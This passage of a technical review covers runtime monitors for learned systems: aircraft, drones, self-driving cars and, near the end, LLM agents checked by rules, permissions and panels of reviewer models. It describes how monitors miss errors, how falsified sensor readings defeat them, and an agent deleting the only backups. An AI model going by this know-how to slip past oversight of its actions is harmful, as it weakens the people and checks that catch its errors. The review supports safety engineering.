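The monitor's estimate of the situation can also be wrong. It estimated the path's bend from nearby points. Averaging over many points reduced noise but could hide a sharp corner, in which case the monitor would use a recoverable set that was too large. With only a few points, noise caused false alarms.

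### A network backed by a lookup table

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses large tables to choose among five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Pagetti (2023) reports that replacing the tables with 45 neural networks would cut memory use from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. But the networks don't reproduce the tables perfectly. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that they do worst in situations that call for a turn. These situations matter most, and a high average accuracy can hide the networks' weakness in them.

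*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* presents a hybrid design that keeps part of the tables as a "safety net". *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how it works. Before the system enters service, engineers divide all possible inputs into boxes, and a verification tool tries to prove for each box that the network gives the same advice as the table. If the proof fails, the safety net stores the table's entries for that box. In flight, the system looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if the current situation isn't there.

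This is stronger than ordinary testing because the table defines the correct answer for every input. But it works only because engineers already had a complete table to compress. Most developers use neural networks because nobody can write such a table for their task, such as recognising a runway in a camera image.

The hybrid also differs from Simplex because nothing checks the network's answer in flight. It therefore doesn't lower any assurance requirement, as Fenn and colleagues concluded. The network still needs assurance evidence, though the proofs may supply much of it.

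### Needless switching and chattering

A monitor can keep a system safe and still make it nearly useless by intervening too often. In the simulations by Jäger and colleagues, the robot was allowed to stray a metre from the path, but on average it was only about 0.4 m away when the monitor switched to a fallback. Giving the monitor two fallbacks with different strengths helped slightly, raising the average deviation at the switch from 0.41 m with the better single fallback to 0.44 m with both.

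Another problem is chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth. Suppose the car in the braking example is moving at 20 m/s with 54 m left, so the brakes take over. Half a second later it has slowed to 17.5 m/s and has 44.6 m left. At that speed the rule requires only 43.2 m, so the network gets control back. If the network accelerates, the brakes take over again after another half second. The car is safe throughout, but the ride would be uncomfortable, and Hobbs and colleagues note that chattering can also wear out actuators.

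The usual remedy is to make it harder for the network to regain control than to keep it. On the pendulum, the fallback took over at an instability index of 1 but returned control only below 0.1. Designers can also latch the fallback so that it stays in control until a specific release condition holds. Nesti and colleagues latched the rover's final stop, so a person had to acknowledge it before the network could drive again. A latch prevents chattering but keeps the network out for longer after a false alarm.

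Specialists disagree about whether safety filters avoid chattering. Hobbs and colleagues recommend them as a smoother alternative to switching. Jäger and colleagues reply that small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn a filter's constraints on and off, which also causes chattering. Both positions can hold if Hobbs and colleagues are describing a filter with a gradual α and clean measurements, and Jäger and colleagues are describing one with a sharp limit or noisy sensors.

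The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard suggested treating repeated use of the fallback during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function isn't working properly.

### When the monitor's measurements are corrupted

The switching rule depends on readings of the system's state, and an attacker or a faulty sensor may supply false ones. Al-Eryani studies this problem for learned controllers that balance the load between mobile-phone masts. The monitor relies partly on measurements from customers' phones, which an attacker can easily obtain and manipulate.

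In the braking example, suppose that the car has two distance sensors, one of which may be giving a false reading. One indicates 70 m and the other 45 m, and the car needs 54.35 m to stop. The monitor would receive the same two readings whether the true distance was 70 m or 45 m, so no amount of computing power could distinguish the two cases. With a third sensor, two readings would agree and the monitor could rely on them.

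Al-Eryani proves a general version of this result. Suppose an attacker can falsify any *q* measurements, and the monitor may interrupt the network only when the system has actually left the region where the network is allowed to operate. The monitor can then guarantee safety if and only if the state can still be worked out from the measurements that remain after removing any 2*q* of them. The number is 2*q* because the true state and the attacker's false version can differ in 2*q* measurements. The attacker falsifies half of these, and the monitor can't determine which half. For the car, *q* is 1, and three sensors are enough because each one alone gives the distance.

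The "if" part of the theorem assumes noise-free measurements. With noise, the guarantee holds only with some probability. The "only if" part still holds, because noise doesn't make the two cases any easier to tell apart.

The monitor may need less information than the full state, since it only has to determine whether the system is near the safety boundary. In Al-Eryani's model of six cells with eight measurements, the monitor could tolerate one falsified measurement if every cell mattered for safety, two if only one particular cell mattered, and three if only the total load mattered. Measurements that the attacker can't influence help even more. With three trusted counters inside the base stations, the monitor could tolerate all six phone-based measurements being false at once.

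If a system doesn't meet the condition, the monitor can still assume the worst state that fits the measurements. Al-Eryani simulated an attack on several monitors. One monitor accepted the attacker's version of events and never called the fallback, and the load deviated to 53 times the safe limit. Another monitor assumed the worst state and kept the deviation below 60% of the limit by handing control to the fallback.

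The attacker can still trigger the fallback at any time with false readings near the threshold. A sensor that always indicates 45 m would force the car to brake whenever it reached 20 m/s. Such false triggers are tolerable for a delivery robot on a pavement, but much less so for an aircraft in the last seconds of an automatic landing.

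## Can a monitor check what a learned perception system sees?

A safety rule such as the braking calculation requires the positions of obstacles. A laser scanner can measure these directly for a factory robot, which stops if anything is closer than its braking distance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), explains why a self-driving car that detects pedestrians with a camera is harder to monitor. No simple rule about pixel values separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. A laser can detect an object but not identify it, and a car that stopped for every object it detected would hardly be able to drive.

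If a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, it outputs a normal-looking list of objects with one missing. To catch the omission, a monitor has to find the pedestrian on its own, and if engineers had a simple and trustworthy way to do that, they wouldn't need the network. Most designs therefore have the monitor check something easier, such as whether the image looks unusual, whether an aircraft is at the right height, or whether anything solid is in the way.

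### Flagging unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the network's training data and rejects inputs that differ too much, because networks tend to do worse on them. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a simple detector for a drone that looks for people on a landing site. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe how it reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

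- brightness, the average grey level
- saturation, the average strength of the colours
- entropy, which measures how widely the grey levels are spread and stands in for contrast
- edges, the share of pixels where the grey level changes sharply

The training images show which values are typical and how they vary together. The detector then calculates a new image's Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image is from the average while allowing for correlations. For two properties that lie *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of *ρ*, the distance is:

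√[(*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²)]

Suppose that brighter images usually contain more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.6. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness but 1.5 below in edges has a distance of 4.7, although neither value is unusual on its own. With a cut-off of 3, the detector accepts the first image and rejects the second. A lower cut-off rejects more odd images but makes the network unavailable more often.

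Such a detector can recognise some camera faults. The DLR team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edges value never rose above 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in images without the tape.

A network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. After the first step, the images already looked different from the training data, but the network still classified most of them correctly. Whatever threshold is chosen, a detector of unfamiliar images will reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

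The team then simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts the others. In one group of tests, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects the network had never learned, so it could not name them correctly. Even in these tests, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

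These tests contained far more unfamiliar images than most systems encounter in service, so they make the detector look better than it would be in practice. If only 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on half of those and 1% of the rest, it makes 50 errors on unfamiliar images and 99 on familiar ones. Even a detector that perfectly identified unfamiliar images would miss those 99 errors, about two-thirds of the total.

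Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch. They also slightly improved monitors that learn what normal operation looks like inside the network, by removing images the network had misclassified from the monitor's examples of normal operation. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing such images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

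### Checking the operating conditions

A domain monitor checks whether the system is within its operational design domain. The DLR engineers designed their network for heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, a camera within 10 degrees of vertical, and a fixed area of an airfield. In October 2022 they flew a six-rotor drone 12 times over two mock landing sites and a group of containers, with mannequins in place of people. On some flights they deliberately exceeded these limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera 45 degrees.

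The flights produced 6,993 images. The team labelled a random 587 of them by hand and compared the labels with the network's detections.

| | All labelled images | Images taken within the stated conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mannequins the network found | 51% | 87% |
| Share of its detections that were right | 74% | 96% |

These results support domain monitoring. Ordinary sensors measure height, speed and tilt, and comparing these readings with fixed limits is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. However, the team chose how many flights would break the limits, and that number partly determines the size of the improvement.

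The network still missed 13% of the mannequins when every condition was within limits, and a domain monitor can't catch those errors. The network can process up to 15 images a second, so it can check several pictures of the same person. If its misses were independent, it would overlook that person in three pictures only 0.2% of the time. But a person in grey clothes on grey concrete may be hard to see in all three.

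The tests also used a monitor that, unlike a real one, ran on the same computer as the network and was not connected to the autopilot. The results therefore show how the network's accuracy depends on flight conditions, but not whether an air taxi would abandon a landing in time.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three kinds of monitor to check a small network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The second used the same four image properties as the DLR detector. The third examined values inside the network and rejected any outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

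The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that had not appeared in training. The network counted as wrong if it missed the runway, reported a false one or outlined the runway too inaccurately. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last column of the table follows from the other results.

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
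|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all the images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Results on the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than results on the full set. The first two monitors did little better than chance, and only the third was clearly more likely to reject a wrong result than a right one.

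Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. They chose simple methods to illustrate the three categories, so more advanced monitors may perform better.

The third monitor did much worse on images the team had deliberately degraded. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor based on values inside the network is sensitive to the same disturbances as the network, so it lacks independence. The monitor of image properties caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting every image. It also rejected nearly every image with the mildest noise, although the network was right on 68% of them.

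### Checking against radar and lidar

A monitor with a different kind of sensor can check whether anything is in the way without recognising it. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues designed such a monitor for a parcel-delivery vehicle (*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, 2023). It uses the vehicle's speed and steering angle to calculate the area needed for braking, adds a margin, and checks with lidar that the area is free. A separate check rejects camera images that are not sharp enough. If either check fails, the vehicle can make an emergency stop, and only a human safety driver can release the brake.

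Researchers have also used sensors to check a network's output directly. Ferreira and colleagues describe one method that compares lidar points with a network's map of the scene, and another that uses a second camera to look for objects the network has missed. Such checks work for shapes and positions but are much less useful for questions of meaning, such as whether a traffic light is red.

A fatal crash in March 2018 shows why a monitor can be useful even if it doesn't identify the objects it detects. A self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reproduces the investigators' timeline, which shows that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and finally between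 "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the system never determined her path. A monitor that checked for any object about to enter the braking area might have slowed the car.

This kind of check intervenes late and crudely. If the network correctly recognises an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the monitor detects only an obstacle and brakes hard.

### Second networks and larger boxes

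If the question does depend on meaning, a second neural network can check the first. But an image that is hard for one network may be hard for the other too, as with separately written programs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this overlap for networks that recognise objects in images. Their measure, error consistency, compares how often two networks are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

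*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the networks fail on exactly the same images. The researchers found that networks with very different designs made remarkably similar errors, but that the overlap between networks and people was only slightly above chance.

For example, two hypothetical networks that are each wrong on 10% of images would be both right or both wrong on 82% of images by chance. If the observed figure is 94%, *κ* is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. Both networks are then wrong on 7% of images, so the second misses up to 70% of the first one's errors, compared with at most 10% if their errors were independent.

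Networks trained on different data or connected to different sensors may have fewer failures in common. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of diverse networks are generally more reliable than their individual members, but they see no feasible way to show that the failures are independent. Some situations are so unusual that every network may lack suitable training examples. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise taxi, and Bloomfield and Rushby question whether any test set would have included such a case.

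Another method corrects the network's output instead of rejecting it. Object detectors draw a box around each object they find, and a box that is too small may leave part of a pedestrian outside. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for calculating how much to enlarge the boxes. Engineers take new images containing objects whose positions are already known and measure how far each detected box would have to grow to cover its object. If they have 999 measurements and want 95% coverage, they extend every side of each future box by the 950th smallest measurement, for example 12 pixels.

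For objects that the network detects, the enlarged box then covers the whole object at least 95% of the time on average, provided future images come from the same distribution as the measured ones. Dario and colleagues cite applications of conformal prediction to railway signals and runways. The method can't recover an object that the network missed, because there is no box to enlarge. In the DLR tests, it would not have recovered the 13% of mannequins that the network missed within its stated conditions.

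Substituting a worst-case value, as in the scheme for estimating tyre friction, has the same limitation. The worst case for an overlooked pedestrian is that someone could be anywhere on the road, and a car designed for that case would never move.

### Separate sensors or a shared model of the world

Engineers disagree about whether a monitor for perception should have its own sensors. Separate sensors avoid a shared cause of failure. The monitor's perception can also be simpler than the primary function's, because it can surround every object with a wide margin without identifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that simpler perception is more trustworthy, but say credible evidence for this is difficult to provide. With separate sensors, the two channels' perceptions also differ more often, which causes false alarms unless the channels exchange information, as in the self-driving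 car design that merges two maps of free space.

Most perception systems work backwards from an image to the objects that produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that this is inherently difficult and gives too much weight to the latest sensor data. The alternative from Jha, Rushby and Shankar reverses the direction. The monitor builds a model of its surroundings from the primary function's inputs. The system keeps this model, uses it to predict what the sensors should report next, and compares the prediction with what they do report.

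For example, suppose the model predicts that the car ahead will be 50 metres away, with an uncertainty of 1 metre, and the radar is equally accurate. A reading of 49 metres is close enough for the system to adjust its estimate to 49.5. A reading of 30 metres differs by about 14 times the combined uncertainty. Such a large error, called a "surprise" in the proposal, triggers a slower and more thorough process that revises the model.

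If a vehicle suddenly disappears, that process might infer that something undetected, such as a white truck against pale clouds, is now blocking the view. It would add the truck to the model and start looking for it, and the car could change lanes as a precaution.

This lets the monitor test the model continuously, unlike a detector that examines one image at a time. But the method can fail when the model and the perception system both miss the same thing. If the model contains no pedestrian and the network doesn't detect one, prediction and observation agree, so there is no surprise.

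*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) states that an assurance argument for the proposal must guard against systematic misperceptions that cause no surprise and show that the system handles surprises safely. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests keeping several possible models. Developers would then have to show with enough confidence that one of them represents the true situation, and that the vehicle's actions are acceptably safe in all of them. If the models allowed for an unseen pedestrian behind every parked van, the car would have to drive very slowly to meet the second requirement.

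Better calibration of the model's probabilities doesn't solve the problem either, because it cannot recover a hazard that the model has no way to represent (*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, 2026).

The two positions are compatible, because a predictive model can combine data from several kinds of sensor. A lidar reading where the model predicts empty road would count as a surprise even if the camera network had detected nothing. Combining the two approaches seems stronger than using either alone, although the evidence is still mostly argument rather than measured performance.

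### Guards that need machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby use "guard" for a monitor that can intervene. In the June 2025 revision of their report on assurance, they divide guards by whether they need machine learning. A guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted area needs only conventional navigation equipment, so engineers can assure it thoroughly. A guard that checks whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian usually needs a learned perception system, and nobody can give strong assurance of what such a system detects.

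They compare several arrangements for a system whose perception and actions both use machine learning:

| Arrangement | Assurance they think possible |
|---|---|
| A conventional guard checks actions against the primary function's picture of the world | Not assurable, because the picture may be wrong |
| The guard has its own learned perception, with no comparison between the two pictures | Not assurable |
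| Two diverse perception systems contribute to one picture, which the guard uses | Weak |
| Any of these plus a conventional backup with simple sensors, such as emergency braking | Strong, if the backup detects the relevant hazards |

The last arrangement relies on the conventional backup for safety and uses the learned guard to reduce how often the backup has to intervene. Suppose the backup would brake hard once every 1,000 kilometres without the learned guard. If the guard recognises nine in ten of these situations earlier and steers or slows gently, hard braking falls to once every 10,000 kilometres. Developers can test a claim of this size, but not a claim that the learned guard almost never fails.

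The difficulty is the condition in the table. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification of US road accidents with 37 categories, many of which are not forward collisions. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions. One response is to fit several simple backups, each designed for narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. A selector then has to recognise the current conditions and choose the right backup, and it may need machine learning as well.

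Developers can sometimes remove the problem by changing the task. An autonomous shuttle bus that shares the road with pedestrians needs sophisticated perception, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that the same bus on an isolated track would not.

Elsewhere, the limits of guards are a reason to also assure the network directly, through careful training data, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "trustworthiness" perspective and their own the "dependability" perspective. They accept that both are necessary when a guard depends on learned perception, but they do not think direct assurance is strong enough yet to support the safety claim. Even if a tool proves that a network's output is stable under small changes to an image, that output can still be wrong.

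*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), also emphasises the whole system. It warns that perception errors carry over into the explicit model of the world that later software relies on. A perception system should therefore report the evidence for a label such as "pedestrian", its uncertainty and the conditions in which the result is valid, and report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. This gives a monitor more information to check, but it depends on the network's estimates of its own uncertainty, which are often poor.

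### How developers check a learned driver on the road

Two well-known checks for self-driving cars are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, and Safety Force Field, from the chip maker Nvidia. Both use explicit rules to prevent unsafe manoeuvres. Mobileye's rule for following another car resembles the braking rule for a car approaching a wall, but subtracts the distance the car ahead needs to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby object that both checks use the same picture of the surroundings as the primary function, so neither protects a pedestrian the perception system has missed.

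Mobileye deals with perception separately, in a design it calls True Redundancy. One system uses only cameras, another uses only radar and lidar, and each builds its own picture of the surroundings. Mobileye argues that it can therefore validate each system with much less driving than the combination would need. The argument holds only if the two systems rarely fail together, which testing them separately can't establish.

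Mobileye's *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* (2024) describes an arrangement of three components, in which a "guardian" checks whether the primary component's answer is valid and the system uses a fallback's answer if it isn't. The arrangement tolerates an error in any one component, but like majority voting among three channels, it offers much less protection if errors have a common cause.

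Nvidia described a design close to Simplex in January 2026, when it presented its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A neural network is trained to turn sensor data into steering and braking, and conventional software runs in parallel as a safeguard. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an evaluator decides whether the neural network can handle the situation confidently and otherwise hands control to the conventional software. How well this protects against perception errors depends on whether the evaluator and the conventional software can detect objects that the neural network misses. Conventional driving software also commonly uses neural networks to recognise objects.

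Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how its driverless taxis choose a path. A large learned model generates the path, and a separate onboard layer checks it before the car follows it. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which the checking layer can test. Waymo's earlier safety reports describe an independent collision-avoidance system that detects objects and can slow or stop the car if the main system doesn't. This system resembles the conventional backup that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but the public descriptions are too general to establish how independent its perception is.

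Most of the outside evidence concerns the complete car. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees did the analysis, but US regulators require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the underlying data.

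Regulators have also found failures. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025, it issued another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A monitor that checks only for imminent collisions might not have prevented the school bus violations, since a car can pass a bus illegally without being about to hit anything. For the same reason, it might not prevent robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews, which Bloomfield and Rushby say San Francisco has reported dozens of times.

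A low crash rate is good evidence that a car is safe, but, as with aircraft, it doesn't measure how much the monitor contributes. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often the learned driving system proposed a dangerous action, how often the monitor stopped it, and how often the monitor intervened unnecessarily.

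## Does the pattern carry over to language models and software agents?

A monitor can test the positions and speeds in a self-driving car's planned path. A large language model, a neural network trained on text, instead produces words, which may be an answer for a reader or a command to a computer system. An agent is software that lets a language model plan and issue such commands. The active-monitor pattern rests on four premises that hold fairly well in flight controls, but only some hold for language models.

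| Premise | Flight controls | Model that writes text | Agent that changes computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety property that a machine can check | Limits on bank angle or on the gap between two commands | Only for some tasks, such as code with tests | Partly, such as "no deletion without a backup" |
| A safe state to fall back to | A standby computer takes over | Withhold the text | Usually, leave the system as it is |
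| Time to intervene | Often a fraction of a second | As long as the reader can wait | Seconds or hours before the action, perhaps none after it |
| A monitor simpler than what it checks | Usually | Rarely, because judging text often takes another language model | Yes for permissions and fixed rules, no for judging whether the action makes sense |

In some ways, a software agent is easier to monitor than an aircraft. A database usually stays intact if nobody touches it, and a proposed command can wait while the monitor checks it. Withholding text is usually harmless, but it can be harmful when a user asks what to do about a poisoning.

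The other two premises are harder to satisfy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, note that conventional software can check the answers to some problems that need AI to solve. But for much of what people do at a computer, a correct result is hard to specify. A program can confirm that a letter to a customer contains no card numbers, but not that the company can keep the promises in it. A monitor that judged the promises would have to understand the letter, which would make it about as hard to verify as the model that wrote it. Guards that need learned perception have the same problem.

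### An agent proposes deleting a database

Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its cloud storage costs. The agent finds a database named "orders-old" that no application has queried for three months, and proposes deleting it. The database holds the only copy of records the company would need to rebuild its order system after a failure.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar mistake. An agent that needs disk space empties a folder of "active" backups because it takes "active" to mean still in progress. The folder holds the only usable restore points. The command is correctly written and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access checks let it through.

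A fixed rule could reject any deletion request that doesn't name a backup from the last 24 hours. If every deletion has to pass through the rule, nobody can delete a database without naming a recent backup, but that backup might not work. For example, the agent might name last night's automatic snapshot, which the platform may delete along with the database. Engineers could strengthen the rule by having a program restore the backup elsewhere and compare it with the original before the deletion goes ahead.

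A permission limit gives the strongest guarantee. If the agent's credentials don't allow deletion, the platform rejects the command regardless of how the agent arrived at it. The guarantee fails if the agent can find other credentials, or if a permitted action has the same effect, such as overwriting every record. A misconfigured limit is a latent fault, so the company should test the limit by trying to delete a worthless database with the agent's credentials. The limit also blocks useful deletions, which someone else then has to carry out.

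A second model can consider things that neither of the other checks covers. For example, it might read the company's recovery plan and find "orders-old" listed there. But it may misread the name just as the first model did. Developers can't guarantee that it will catch an error, only measure its miss rate on test cases.

The company could also let the agent mark a database for deletion but not delete it, and have the platform wait seven days before erasing the data. People could then cancel the deletion, but only if someone notices the problem within the week, which is unlikely for records that people need only after a failure.

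### Proposals from 2026

In He and Yu's proposal, a panel of models must approve each change an agent requests to a company's infrastructure. The agent submits the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards and a record of its evidence. Software scores the risk and selects two, four or seven reviewers from different model families. Each reviewer has a role, such as security or backup and recovery, and those in critical roles can veto the change. Only a separate gate can make the change, after checking the reviewers' signed votes.

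He and Yu sketch a proof that no change goes through without the required votes if the gate works as designed and nothing can bypass it. But they treat the safety of an approved change only as a matter of probability.

They tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios, using 100 to calibrate it and the rest to evaluate it. The results below exclude scenarios without a clear right answer.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
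|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of identical models | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models with different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials (120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times). The result is promising, but He and Yu wrote the scenarios from templates and checked the labels themselves. The reviewers' roles also closely match the hazards in the templates, which include lost backups and excessive access rights. When the reviewers had generic roles, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes. The panel of identical models used a small, fast model, whereas the mixed panel could use stronger ones, so diversity may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also did not test a single independent reviewer, the arrangement in the database example.

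*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) proposes a runtime assurance layer for mobile-phone networks in which several AI controllers work at once. The paper reviews earlier research and presents an architecture, but does not test it. In its example, one controller decides to switch off a radio carrier to save energy while traffic is low, and the assurance layer approves. Before the carrier goes off, another controller predicts a surge in demand. Neither controller has made a mistake, but the approval relied on an assumption that no longer holds. The layer would record the assumptions behind each decision and recheck them before execution. Here it would reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off.

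An approval to delete a database can go out of date in the same way if the backup expires between the vote and the deletion. The design by He and Yu ties each vote to a numbered state of the system, so an approval lapses once another change goes through the gate. But a backup that expires on a timer might not count as such a change, so the approval could remain valid.

Belter and Głąbowski would also let the layer reverse a decision after execution. This requires a record of the earlier state and a procedure for restoring it, and they acknowledge that some actions can't simply be reversed. Time is another constraint. Some network controllers work in cycles of between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, and the check has to share each cycle with the decision and its execution:

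time for the check ≤ length of the cycle − time to decide − time to execute

If a 100-millisecond cycle spends 60 milliseconds on the decision and 20 on execution, 20 milliseconds remain for the check. He and Yu's panel took a median of 1.45 seconds even for low-risk changes, which is too slow for such a cycle. The panel suits changes that can wait, such as deleting a database.

### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

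A second model is useful as a monitor only if it rejects the first model's errors. Several studies since 2025 have measured how often models fail together, and all of them found that this happens more often than it would if the models' errors were independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's anti-missile experiment with AI agents instead of students. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. One common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

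When two programs from different agent systems both failed at least once, they often failed on exactly the same inputs (87 of 158 pairs). In those 87 pairs, a program that monitored its partner by comparing results could have missed every failure.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average before voting was about 173. Even with voting, the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

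*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and a safety monitor matters most in unusual cases like these.

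Models that judge text also fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

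9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Many items were ambiguous by design, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible readings.

A monitor could accept an answer only if every judge agrees, rather than following the majority. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. A unanimity rule would therefore have rejected about two-thirds of the items, and one in eleven of the answers it accepted would still have been wrong.

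In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Adding more models doesn't remove the overlap in their failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are few, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. He and Yu used the same kind of statistical model to simulate their panel of correlated reviewers, and estimated that the panel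 would approve 0.8% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at a correlation of 1. If Chen's finding applies to infrastructure reviews, the estimates for partly correlated reviewers may be too low.

### Would a different model family help?

An obvious remedy is to choose a monitor from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 openly available models, which judged the same true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

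chance that both accept it = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

As in Littlewood and Miller's model, the second term is a covariance. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within families. Both models then accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26, the average across families, lowers this overlap to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, the overlap falls to 6.8%.

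The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Both methods used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, so the results may differ for written verdicts. Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with students, disagreement between an average pair of programs would have exposed at least 98% of errors, although those programs made far fewer errors.

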